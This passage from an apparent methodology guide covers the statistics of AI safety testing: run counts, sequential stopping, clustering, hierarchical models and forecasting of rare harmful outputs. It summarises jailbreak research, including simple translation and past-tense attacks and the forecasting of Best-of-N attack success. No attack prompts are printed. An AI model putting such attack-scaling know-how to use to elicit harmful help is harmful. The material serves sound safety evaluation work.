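These planning figures are rough when the tester expects only a few failures. Fisher's exact test suits small counts better. It takes the total number of failures as given and calculates how often chance would split them between the conditions at least as unevenly as observed. With this test, a tester needs about 470 runs in each condition to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 5% one.

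With 10 runs in each condition, a difference is significant at the 5% level under Fisher's test only if the failure counts are at least as far apart as 0 and 5, 1 and 7, or 2 and 8. If the true failure rates are 5% and 10%, the chance of such a result is about one in a thousand. If one condition never fails, the other must fail about 60% of the time for the test to have an 83% chance of detecting the difference. Finding "no significant difference" with 10 runs each is therefore almost no evidence that two versions are equally safe.

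Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too conservative in small samples and prefer Bayesian comparisons, which also give the probability that one rate is higher than the other. The choice of method can change the conclusion. If the old version fails in 0 of 10 runs and the new one in 3 of 10, Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.21, which most readers would take as no evidence of a change. With uniform priors, the Bayesian comparison gives a 95.5% probability that the new version fails more often.

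Part of the gap arises because the p-value counts differences in both directions. Much of the rest comes from the uniform priors, which treat the two failure rates as unrelated and so make a large difference quite plausible before the test begins. Two versions of one model usually behave alike on most items, and a prior that reflected this would give a probability well below 95.5%. Three failures against none are a good reason to make more runs, but they don't show that the new version is worse.

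### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a tester plans to run an item 59 times and, if no run fails, to claim that the item fails in fewer than 5% of runs. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the claim is false, but the tester will still make it 4.8% of the time. This is within the 5% error rate that the method allows.

If one of the 59 runs fails, the tester can continue until the 95% upper bound falls below 5%. This takes 93 runs with one failure in total, 124 with two, and 153 with three. But if the tester checks at each of these points and stops at the first favorable result, each added check raises the chance of falsely claiming that the failure rate is below 5%. The last column gives the number of runs needed under a stricter rule, explained below.

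| Failures so far | Runs at which the ordinary bound falls below 5% | Chance of a false claim by then | Runs under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 4.8% | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 7.5% | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 9.3% | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 10.6% | 193 |

Each check would be valid on its own, but four checks together more than double the risk of making the false claim, and a tester with no limit on runs would be certain to make it eventually. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes this kind of peeking as a form of "p-hacking", because an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the tester chooses the number of runs before seeing the data.

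The simplest remedy is to state the number of runs in advance and keep to it. If one of 59 planned runs fails, the tester reports that failure and an upper bound of 7.8% on the failure rate. But a fixed count can waste money. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) considers evaluators who pay for every query and want to stop once their estimate is accurate enough.

Such evaluators can use a confidence sequence. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) defines it as a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all contain the true value with a probability of at least 95%. They can then check the interval after every run and stop at any time, but the intervals are somewhat wider than if the number of runs were fixed in advance.

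The stricter rule in the table applies the same idea to the 5% claim. The tester starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 (about 1.042) after each pass and by 0.01/0.05 (0.2) after each failure. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at a 1% failure rate divided by its probability at a 5% failure rate. The tester stops and claims a failure rate below 5% when the score reaches 20.

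If the true rate is exactly 5%, the average factor is

0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

At higher failure rates the average is below 1, so the score does not grow on average when the claim is false. Because the score also starts at 1 and never becomes negative, it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the tester continues. With no failures the score reaches 20 after 73 runs, 14 more than the fixed plan requires, and each failure adds about 40 runs. The tester has to choose the 1% in advance, and a different choice would also be valid but would change the number of runs.

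This rule could run for a long time on a bad item. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a rule that samples responses to one prompt until either the upper limit falls to the tolerated rate or the lower limit rises above it. In the email example, the tester can keep a second score that tests for a rate above 5%, multiplying it by 0.85/0.95 after each pass and by 0.15/0.05 = 3 after each failure. Three failures in the first three runs bring this score to 27, which is enough to stop.

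To get an interval instead of a yes or no, testers can apply such a test to every possible failure rate and keep the rates it does not reject. *Universal Inference* (2019) builds confidence sequences from likelihood ratios, which the email scores also use, and *CELEUS* (2026) applies a related betting method to language model evaluation.

Some Bayesians see no need to correct for the reason a tester stopped. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) invokes the Stopping Rule Principle, which says that Bayesian conclusions depend only on the prior and the data. This is correct about Bayesian probabilities, but they carry a different guarantee, which is that at most 5% of all such claims will be wrong if true rates follow the prior. With a uniform prior, the probability that the rate is below 5% reaches 95% after 58 clean runs, or after 92 runs with one failure, in each case one run earlier than the ordinary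 bound. A tester who stops at those points will falsely claim that an item with a 5% failure rate is below 5% slightly more often than the table shows. The Bayesian guarantee doesn't help someone who suspects that a developer tests mostly borderline models, but a confidence sequence protects against that case.

The same paper recommends stopping when the interval is narrow enough, whatever the estimated rate. This reduces the temptation to stop on a good result but doesn't eliminate it, because for rates near zero the interval is narrowest when there are no failures.

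### Testing many behaviors at once

Most safety tests cover many behaviors, and each additional comparison adds a chance of error. Suppose a tester compares two versions of a model on 20 behaviors, each at the 5% significance level, and the versions behave the same. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 tests uses a level of 0.25%. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the comparisons are independent. Although this level is 20 times stricter, the number of runs needed only about doubles. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 5% one with 80% power takes about 820 runs in each condition instead of 430, and a 5% bound takes 117 clean runs instead of 59.

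A tester doesn't need the correction to claim that all 20 behaviors have failure rates below 5%, provided the tester makes the claim only if all 20 bounds are below 5%. If even one behavior has a higher rate, the tester can make the claim only if that behavior's bound is still below 5%, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The correction becomes necessary when the tester picks out results afterwards, for example by announcing the 12 behaviors that passed and saying little about the other 8.

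Individual items raise the same problem. If each of the 50 email requests has a true failure rate of 6%, there is a 77% chance that at least one of them fails in 4 or more of its 20 runs. A tester who reports that request as a special weakness with a 20% failure rate is probably mistaking chance for a real difference. New runs of the same request would show whether its failure rate is really higher.

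Strict correction for multiple comparisons can be a mistake when a test is meant as an early warning. It reduces false alarms by making real changes harder to detect, and missing a safety problem may be far worse than doing some extra runs. A sensible procedure is to flag results at the uncorrected significance level, then retest the flagged behaviors on new runs and correct for the number retested.

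### What 3, 5 or 10 runs can support

Many testers use the same small number of runs for every item. Larsen recommends at least three per prompt when results from several temperatures are combined, because the majority verdict of three runs agreed with that of all 20 runs 95% of the time. Larsen suggests more runs for high-stakes decisions. That 95% measures agreement between verdicts, not confidence in a bound on the failure rate. If three runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 63%.

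A small fixed number of runs per request keeps a test practical and is enough to find frequent failures, as the table shows. Running each of the 50 email requests 59 times would take 2,950 runs, while running each three times would take 150. If each run is an agent working for an hour, that difference can determine whether the test is feasible.

| True failure rate | At least one failure in 3 runs | In 5 runs | In 10 runs |
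|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |

Three runs can show that the model sometimes helps with a request, but they are too few to show that it rarely does. A model that fails on an item 10% of the time will still pass all three runs 73% of the time, and much rarer failures usually won't appear in 10 runs either.

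A few runs can also be enough to detect a very large difference between two conditions. With five runs each, 0 failures against 4 is significant at the 5% level by Fisher's test. With three runs each on a single item, even the largest possible difference, 0 against 3, is not significant (p = 0.10). Three runs on each of many items can still support a claim about the average over those items, because that average uses all the runs.

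Small numbers of runs are most useful for screening. The tester runs every item five times, then runs the items that failed at least once many more times. The final estimate for those items should come only from the new runs, because selecting items that failed inflates their failure rate in the first five. For example, items with a true failure rate of 5% that fail at least once in five runs will fail in 22% of those runs on average.

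## When do more items matter more than more runs?

Running 50 requests 20 times each produces 1,000 responses, but they cover only 50 requests. A general claim about this kind of request therefore has to account for both which requests were chosen and random variation between runs. Adding requests and adding runs both increase precision. Which helps more depends on how much the failure rate varies between requests.

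### The variance of a test score

In Miller's notation, a single run of item i scores xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the item's own failure rate and εᵢ is chance. If the tester runs the item K times and averages the results, xᵢ stays the same while the chance parts partly cancel. If one run has a chance variance of σᵢ², the average of K independent runs has a chance variance of σᵢ²/K. Averaging over n independently drawn items then divides everything by n:

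variance of the test score = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n

Var(x) is the between-item variance, and E[σ²] is the run-to-run variance averaged over items. More items reduce both terms, but more runs reduce only the second.

Miller gives the example of a test in which the items' true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that Var(x) = 1/12 and E[σ²] = 1/6. Compared with a single run, running every item twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, four runs cut it by half, and six runs cut it by five ninths. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the between-item variance, Var(x), remains. Doubling the number of items halves the variance, however many times each item is run.

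Miller advises testers to stop adding runs once E[σ²]/K is much smaller than Var(x). Testers can skip repeated runs altogether if the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, because they can read that token's probability directly, which gives xᵢ without chance variation. Safety tests with long responses rarely allow this.

### How many independent runs 1,000 responses are worth

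The share of the total variance that lies between items is

ρ = Var(x)/(Var(x) + E[σ²])

This is also the correlation between two runs of the same item. It is 0 if every item has the same failure rate and 1 if every item either always fails or never does. Substituting it into the variance formula gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally precise:

effective sample size = nK/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

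If ρ = 0.5 in the email test, a request that fails in one run has a 53% chance of failing in another, compared with an overall failure rate of 6%. In one failure pattern with this correlation, about three quarters of the 50 requests fail in less than 1% of their runs, and about two requests fail in more than half.

The 1,000 responses then carry as much information as 1,000/10.5, or about 95, independent ones, and the margin of error on the 6% failure rate grows from ±1.5 to ±4.8 percentage points. With unlimited runs, the effective sample size approaches n/ρ, which is 100 here, so running these 50 requests more than 20 times each would add almost no information about other requests.

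| Correlation between runs of one request | Effective sample size, 20 runs each | With unlimited runs | Margin on 6%, 20 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | No limit | ±1.5 points |
| 0.1 | 345 | 500 | ±2.5 points |
| 0.5 | 95 | 100 | ±4.8 points |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | ±6.6 points |

The tester can find the margin without knowing ρ by computing one failure rate for each request and treating the 50 rates as 50 observations. With ρ = 0.5, their standard deviation is about 17 points, and dividing by √50 gives a standard error of 2.4 points. The last margin in the table extends below zero, for the same reasons that the normal interval is unreliable near zero. A rough fix is to use the effective sample size, 95 instead of 1,000, in the Wilson formula, which gives an interval from 2.7% to 12.7%.

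If the claim concerns only the same 50 requests, between-item variance does not contribute to the margin, which is then ±1.0 point. With ρ = 0.5, the simple formula's margin of ±1.5 points is too wide for this claim and much too narrow for the broad one.

The same 1,000 runs would be more informative about requests in general if the tester spread them over more requests:

| Requests | Runs of each | Effective sample size | Margin on 6% |
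|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 95 | ±4.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 182 | ±3.5 points |
| 200 | 5 | 333 | ±2.5 points |
| 500 | 2 | 667 | ±1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±1.5 points |

One run of each request is the best use of a fixed number of runs if requests cost nothing. But someone has to write each request and check that experts would agree on what counts as a failure. If a new item costs c times as much as a run, the variance for a given budget is smallest at

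K = √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 and items that cost as much as 16 runs, the best choice is 4 runs per item. With ρ = 0.1, it is 12. When each run is an hour of work by an agent, an item may cost about as much as one run (c close to 1), and it is better to use many items with very few runs each. But a single run per item cannot show which requests fail repeatedly, so a tester who wants to find and fix weak points still needs repeated runs.

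### Requests that share a scenario

The formula assumes that the tester draws each item independently. But testers often write several versions of one idea. The 50 email requests might consist of 10 scenarios, such as a jealous ex-partner or a suspicious employer, with five requests for each. If the model is weak on one scenario, it will tend to fail on all five requests.

Clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, account for this. Miller's version starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for pairs of items in the same cluster:

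SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different items i and j within a cluster, and s̄ is the average score. A product is positive when both items score above average or both score below it, so similar scores within a cluster widen the interval. If the items in a cluster are unrelated, the products tend to cancel out.

Miller applied the method to three tests of Anthropic models. DROP asks several questions about each passage of text, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. RACE-H also groups questions by passage, but its ratio was only 1.10. MGSM has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 mathematics problems in multiple languages, and its ratio was 1.88. Dividing 2,500 by the square of that ratio shows that the questions are equivalent to about 700 independent ones. That is more than 250, so the translations add information,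 but far less than new problems would.

In the email test, suppose that differences between scenarios account for a quarter of the total variance, differences between requests within a scenario for another quarter, and differences between runs for half. The variance of the failure rate is then

0.0141/10 + 0.0141/50 + 0.0282/1,000 = 0.00172

The margin grows from ±4.8 to ±8.1 points, which is more than the failure rate, and the effective sample size falls from 95 to 33. With only 10 scenarios, the effective sample size could not exceed 40 even with unlimited requests and runs.

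The bootstrap can also give an interval if it resamples the data at the right level. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on agents that operate software, warns that resampling only individual runs greatly understates the uncertainty. Its method resamples scenarios, then environment configurations within each scenario, then runs.

A simpler cluster bootstrap resamples whole scenarios and keeps all the data in each. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the hierarchical version is more conservative because it also reflects variation within groups (here, scenarios). Neither version adds information about scenarios the tester never wrote. If none of the 10 scenarios produced a failure, every resampled dataset would also have none, and the interval would have zero width, as the normal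 interval does.

An average can also hide a scenario in which a model does poorly. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cites a benchmark in which no model was consistently best across scenarios, though some led the overall ranking. A tester should therefore report failure rates by scenario as well as the average, although each scenario's rate will be much less certain than the average.

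### Hierarchical models

A separate failure rate for each request is based on only 20 runs, while a single rate for all requests hides the differences between them. Hierarchical models are a compromise, which statisticians call partial pooling. They treat the requests' failure rates as coming from a common distribution, estimate that distribution from all the data, and use it to improve the estimate for each request.

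In one such model, the beta-binomial, each item has its own failure rate, and those rates follow a Beta distribution with mean p. A second number, φ, sets how alike the items are, and the correlation between runs of one item is 1/(1 + φ). If p and φ are known, the estimate for an item that fails k times in K runs is

(k + pφ)/(K + φ)

Suppose one email request fails in 4 of its 20 runs, a raw rate of 20%. If ρ = 0.5, then φ = 1 and the estimate is 19.3%, close to the raw rate. If the requests are much more alike, with ρ = 0.02 and φ = 49, the estimate falls to 10.1%, because the four failures are then more likely to be due to chance.

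Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a Bayesian framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models. It can handle data in which repeated runs are nested within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains. They recommend it especially for small datasets, such as when an agent's runs are too expensive to repeat often.

One of their examples uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with 10 repeats per task for each model. The full dataset has 11,650 observations from o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview, some of them at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, the models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A beta-binomial model predicted the data better than a binomial model that didn't give each task its own rate. When results are this consistent, ρ is close to 1 and another 10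 repeats would add little information. The tester needs more tasks, preferably ones the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail.

The average itself can also depend on the method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed about 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all the items gives about 78%, while the hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, near 65%. Luettgau and colleagues prefer the midpoint, but the choice depends on the claim. Weighting the domains equally would be misleading for a claim about use in which most requests involve reasoning. Safety testers face the same choice when a test contains 40 requests about email accounts and 10 about bank accounts.

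*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and finds that hierarchical Bayesian models give the most stable results on an agentic benchmark. Their estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the cluster bootstrap. Stability is useful, but stable estimates can still be wrong, because a prior pulls estimates from small datasets towards the same value whether or not that value is correct. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) also notes that prior information about model performance can be hard to elicit and express as a distribution.

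HiBayES (Luettgau and colleagues) treats two models as equivalent when the credible interval of one lies entirely inside that of the other. This rule seems wrong for safety claims, since an interval can contain another simply because it is wide. A developer who tests an old version thoroughly and a new one only a few times could get a narrow interval inside a wide one, and would then declare the versions equally safe for lack of data. A better rule is to choose in advance the largest acceptable increase in the failure rate and check that the whole interval for the difference lies below it.

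### Comparing two models

When a tester compares two models on the same items, much of the between-item variance can cancel. A request that is hard for the old version of a model to refuse is usually hard for the new one too. The tester can use this by computing the difference between the versions on each item and analysing those differences, which is called a paired comparison. Miller gives the number of items it requires:

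n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/δ²

For a 5% significance level and 80% power, z₁ + z₂ is the 2.80 used earlier for comparing two conditions. The difference to detect is δ, and K_A and K_B are the runs per item for models A and B, whose average run-to-run variances are σ²_A and σ²_B. The remaining term, ω², is the variance of the true difference between the models from item to item:

ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B)

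It is small when the two models find the same items difficult.

In Miller's example with 198 items, increasing the runs per item from 1 to 10 lowers the detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 points. Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5 points because of a small arithmetic error. The paper uses ω² = 1/9, but its assumed variances and correlation of 0.5 give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. The same error raises the number of items needed to detect a 3-point difference without run-to-run noise from about 727 to 969. With the corrected figures, the extra runs lower the detectable difference by slightly more than Miller reports.

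In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured run-to-run noise and item noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models and settings. In paired comparisons, run-to-run noise was typically larger. On the mathematics test MATH500, where each model answered each question about 1,000 times, the standard error from the choice of questions was usually less than half of that from repeated runs. It was about a sixth of that from repeated runs when two models trained from the same starting model were compared on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

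This is compatible with Miller's results, because item variance cancels only in comparisons between models. Wang found that a model's accuracy on individual questions roughly follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is its average accuracy. This is the beta-binomial model with φ = 1, so ρ = 0.5 and half the variance of a single model's score comes from differences between items. If two models have the same true accuracy on every question, all the item variance cancels in the difference between their scores and only run-to-run noise remains.

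The next table gives the margin on the difference between two versions in the email test that each fail about 6% of the time, with 50 requests and ρ = 0.5 for each version. The first column is the correlation between the two versions' true failure rates across requests.

| Correlation between versions | 1 run per request | 20 runs per request | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±9.3 points | ±6.7 points | ±6.6 points |
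| 0.5 | ±8.1 points | ±4.9 points | ±4.7 points |
| 0.9 | ±6.9 points | ±2.5 points | ±2.1 points |
| 1 | ±6.6 points | ±1.5 points | 0 |

More runs help a lot if the versions fail on the same requests, but soon stop helping if they fail on different ones. An ordinary update might leave most failure rates nearly unchanged. New safety training could instead fix one group of requests and make another worse, which would lower the correlation between the versions' failure rates. All of Wang's data come from tests of correct answers, and Wang cautions that the findings may not hold elsewhere. Wang also does not adjust for clusters of related questions.

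Temperature also matters, because lowering it turns noise that more runs could reduce into noise that only more items can reduce. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that run-to-run noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Miller's evenly spread example shows why. The rounding at temperature 0 triples the between-item variance from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance for a single run at normal temperature.

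To find out which source of noise is larger, the tester needs at least two runs per item and a correction. The items' observed failure rates vary partly by chance, so their variance overstates Var(x) by E[σ²]/K. In the email test with ρ = 0.5 and two runs per request, the uncorrected estimate would be 50% too high. The error can be larger when comparing two models, because the true item noise is smaller. With five answers per MATH500 question, Wang's uncorrected estimate of the paired item variance had a relative error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

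Some testers measure noise by repeating the whole test and reporting how much the overall score varies. This leaves out item noise, because every repetition uses the same items. It is also an inefficient way to measure run-to-run noise. In Wang's simulation of 100 items with five runs each, the estimate based on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on how much results varied within each item.

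### When five or ten responses per item are too few

The variance formula applies to an average of pass and fail marks, where errors on different items tend to cancel. Other scores are based on comparisons made within each item, and the errors in those comparisons can add up across items. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024; EACL 2026), Homan, Korn and colleagues found that even 5 to 10 responses per item are too few for many common metrics.

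They started from ratings of how offensive or toxic social media posts were, with five raters per post. They fitted statistical distributions to the ratings, then simulated human ratings and the responses of two models. Model A drew its responses from the same distribution as the people, and model B from a slightly distorted one. They then varied the numbers of items and responses to see when a test would detect that A was better.

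The best balance between items and responses per item depended on the metric. One metric counted the items on which one model came closer than the other to the average human rating, and it benefited more from additional items. Another averaged the absolute distance between each model's ratings and the human ones. With 1,000 items, reaching significance on this metric took at least 25 responses per item. For a fixed total number of responses, using fewer items with as many as 100 responses each could make the second metric more sensitive.

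A similar problem can arise in a safety test. Suppose two versions of a model each fail 10% of the time on every request, and a tester reports the average absolute difference between their failure rates on each request. The true value is zero, but chance alone produces an average difference of about 13 points with 5 runs per request for each version, and about 3.4 points with 100. Adding requests with 5 runs each would only bring the result closer to 13 points. The difference between the two versions' average failure rates doesn't have this bias, because positive and negative errors cancel.

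Homan and colleagues simulated ratings on a scale, so their figures of 25 and 100 are not minimum run counts for pass/fail safety tests. Their result matters most when a claim depends on individual items, such as "no request fails more than 5% of the time" or "the new version is no worse on any request". They also state that significance tests don't account for sampling bias, which arises when the data don't represent the cases of interest.

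### Requests unlike those in the test

All these formulas estimate the between-item variance from the items the tester has. The tester can use them to generalize to other items from the same process, but not to kinds of request that the process never produces. If every email request is in English, the variance between them can't be used to estimate how the model responds in Zulu.

Suppose 30% of real requests take forms absent from the test, and the model's true failure rate on the other 70% is 6%. Its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 4.2%, if it never fails on the missing forms, to 34.2%, if it always does. More runs or more requests of the existing kinds would not narrow this range. Narrowing it requires data on the missing requests or an assumption about how similar they are to the tested ones.

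In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that this gap is common in jailbreak tests. Widely used sets contain only about 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and many of them are short, in English and repetitive in structure. Beyer and colleagues suggest that this lack of variety helps explain why simple attacks work, such as translating a request or putting it in the past tense.

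Researchers often use only part of these sets, and Beyer and colleagues cite evaluations with as few as 40 or 50 prompts. Many papers include little or no explanation of how the prompts were chosen. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, even if the model always responds the same way to a given prompt. Results from two papers that use different subsets may therefore differ only because of the prompts. Beyer and colleagues accept small samples as a proof of concept when computing power is limited. They recommend using the full dataset where possible and otherwise a fixed subset that everyone shares. Sharing a subset makes comparisons fairer but doesn't make the prompts more realistic.

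When test items are drawn at random from a population, the formulas apply to that population. The tester might take 20,000 logged requests about access to accounts, draw 500 at random and run each once. If the model fails on 6% of them, the margin is ±2.1 points, which accounts for chance in both which requests are drawn and how the model responds on each run. Beyer and colleagues suggest that researchers could select cases by hand from collections of real conversations such as WildChat. This can find realistic examples, but it loses the statistical guarantee of a random draw. Even a random sample represents only the log, which may miss disguised requests and people who start using the model after its release.

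Paraphrases test whether a result depends on the exact wording. If a request never fails in 20 runs but three of its five paraphrases fail, the original result was too specific to support a claim about that kind of request. Paraphrases belong to the same scenario as the original, so the tester should analyse them as a cluster. In the example with 10 scenarios, the effective sample size would stay below 40 however many paraphrases were added.

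Held-out scenarios test whether results extend to new situations. The tester sets aside whole scenarios that nobody uses while training the model, adjusting its instructions or refining the test, and runs them only at the end. Setting aside individual requests is a weaker check, because similar requests remain in the main set. It also helps if a different person writes the held-out scenarios. Broadwater's two sets of items gave very different failure rates for Gemma at the same temperature, so a second set can change the result far more than extra runs would.

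Suppose a second author, who has not seen the first 50 email requests, writes 50 more, and the model fails in 20% of the runs on these, compared with 6% on the first set. With 20 runs per request and ρ = 0.5 in both sets, the gap of 14 points is 2.9 standard errors, so chance in the choice of requests probably doesn't explain it. The tester should report both rates, because averaging them to 13% would hide how strongly the result depends on who wrote the requests. Two authors are too few to predict the failure rate on a third author's requests.

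## What can be said about failures too rare to appear in the test?

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100 failures in a million uses, but a test of 1,000 runs has only a 9.5% chance of showing one or more. If all 1,000 runs pass, the zero-failure bound is 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. Repeating the test until such failures appear soon takes too many runs to be practical. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth as large takes ten million runs.

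Testers can instead extrapolate from a smaller test, or concentrate on the inputs most likely to cause failures and correct the estimate for that selection. Either way, the result depends on how the failures are spread across the inputs.

### Why the average rate is not enough

Suppose the average failure rate in a test is 1%. If every item fails 1% of the time, about 63% of the items will fail at least once in 100 runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If 1% of the items always fail and the rest never do, only 1% will fail, however many runs there are. A million uses would produce about 10,000 failures in either case. But in the first case almost anyone who keeps trying will eventually get a harmful response, while in the second only people who make one of the requests that always fail will get one.

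An item with failure rate p passes N independent runs with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Averaging over all items, written E, gives the share of items that fail at least once:

share failing in N runs = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᴺ]

For a given average rate, this share is largest when every item has the same rate. For other cases, the tester can use the Beta distribution from the beta-binomial model described earlier, written here with two parameters α and β and an average of α/(α + β). After j clean runs of an item, the probability that the next run also passes is (β + j)/(α + β + j), so

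E[(1 − p)ᴺ] = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

For large N, this product shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). When α is small, many items have failure rates very close to zero, so the share of items that have never failed falls slowly as N grows.

In the email test, a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between runs of the same request corresponds to α = 0.06 and β = 0.94. The table gives the share of requests that fail at least once, with the average failure rate held at 6%.

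| Runs of each request | Every request fails 6% of the time | Beta, ρ = 0.1 | Beta, ρ = 0.5 | 6% of requests always fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 10 | 46% | 35% | 16% | 6% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 75% | 27% | 6% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 93% | 36% | 6% |

If ρ = 0.5, someone who makes one request ten times therefore has a 16% chance of getting help, compared with 46% if every request had the same rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the chance changes if the person picks a new request at random each time. The attempts are then independent draws at the average rate, so the chance is 46% however the rates are distributed across requests.

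Experiments also show that running each prompt more times can reveal many more failing prompts even when the average failure rate barely changes. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), a follow-up to the stress tests described earlier, reports two separate tests of 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts, one with five runs per prompt and the other with 150. Qwen 2.5 7B failed in 7.50% of responses in the short test and 7.54% in the long one, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the failure rate was 0.63% in both tests, while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290.

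More runs expose more failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times on each of five small open models, at a temperature of 1. When the models always took the most probable token, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 runs, Llama did so at least once for 74% of the requests and Qwen for 64%. These counts are very sensitive to scorer errors, since a scorer that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 would make 63% of safe requests appear to fail.

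### Forecasting many attempts from a few

Feng and colleagues use the Beta distribution to forecast what happens when someone tries the same request many more times than the tester did. Their method, SABER, has three steps:

1. Run each request n times and count its failures.
2. Find the values of α and β that make these counts most probable.
3. Take the share of requests that failed at least once in n runs, and extend it to N runs:

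share at N = 1 − (1 − share at n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 10 of the 50 email requests fail at least once in 20 runs, and the fitted α is 0.06. The forecast share of requests that fail at least once in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.8 × (20/1,000)^0.06, or about 37%. A simpler method would treat each request's observed failure rate as its true rate. The 40 requests without a failure would then have a rate of zero, so the forecast could never exceed 20%.

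Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three automated attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but its results table supports 1.66.) With data from only 40 of the 159 requests, the average error rose to 2.9 points.

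The remaining errors mostly made the models look safer than they were. SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. In the largest error, it forecast 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. The attacks succeeded at least once on 72% or more of the requests in every combination, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that rarely fail.

Broadwater and Broadwater's counts allow a harder check. A Beta distribution matched to Qwen's five-run results, with an average rate of 7.50% and 771 failing prompts, predicts about 1,460 failing prompts in 150 runs, and the actual number was 1,554. For Gemma, the prediction is about 210 and the actual number was 290, though some of that shortfall may be chance because the fit used only 84 failing prompts. The simpler method could have predicted at most 771 and 84. The Beta distribution therefore predicts many of the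 failing prompts that five runs miss, but its forecasts are again too low, and the relative error is larger for Gemma, which fails less often.

Any Beta distribution also assumes that every request eventually fails, which the data can't confirm or rule out. Feng and colleagues offer a variant in which a fraction π of the requests never fails, so the forecast levels off at 1 − π. If 40 email requests pass all 20 runs, the tester can't tell how many of them have a failure rate of zero and how many have a rate of 1 in 10,000. The difference hardly affects a forecast for 50 attempts, but it can largely determine one for a million.

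### Extrapolating from the worst requests

SABER keeps the requests fixed and increases the attempts. After release, a model also receives far more different requests than any test contains, and a few of them may be much more likely to cause a failure than anything the tester wrote. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how bad the worst of these will be. The authors, most of them at Anthropic, estimate the failure rate p of every request in the test and convert it to a score:

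score = −log(−log p)

They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score higher. They extend the line to a fraction of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n requests, then convert that score back to a failure rate.

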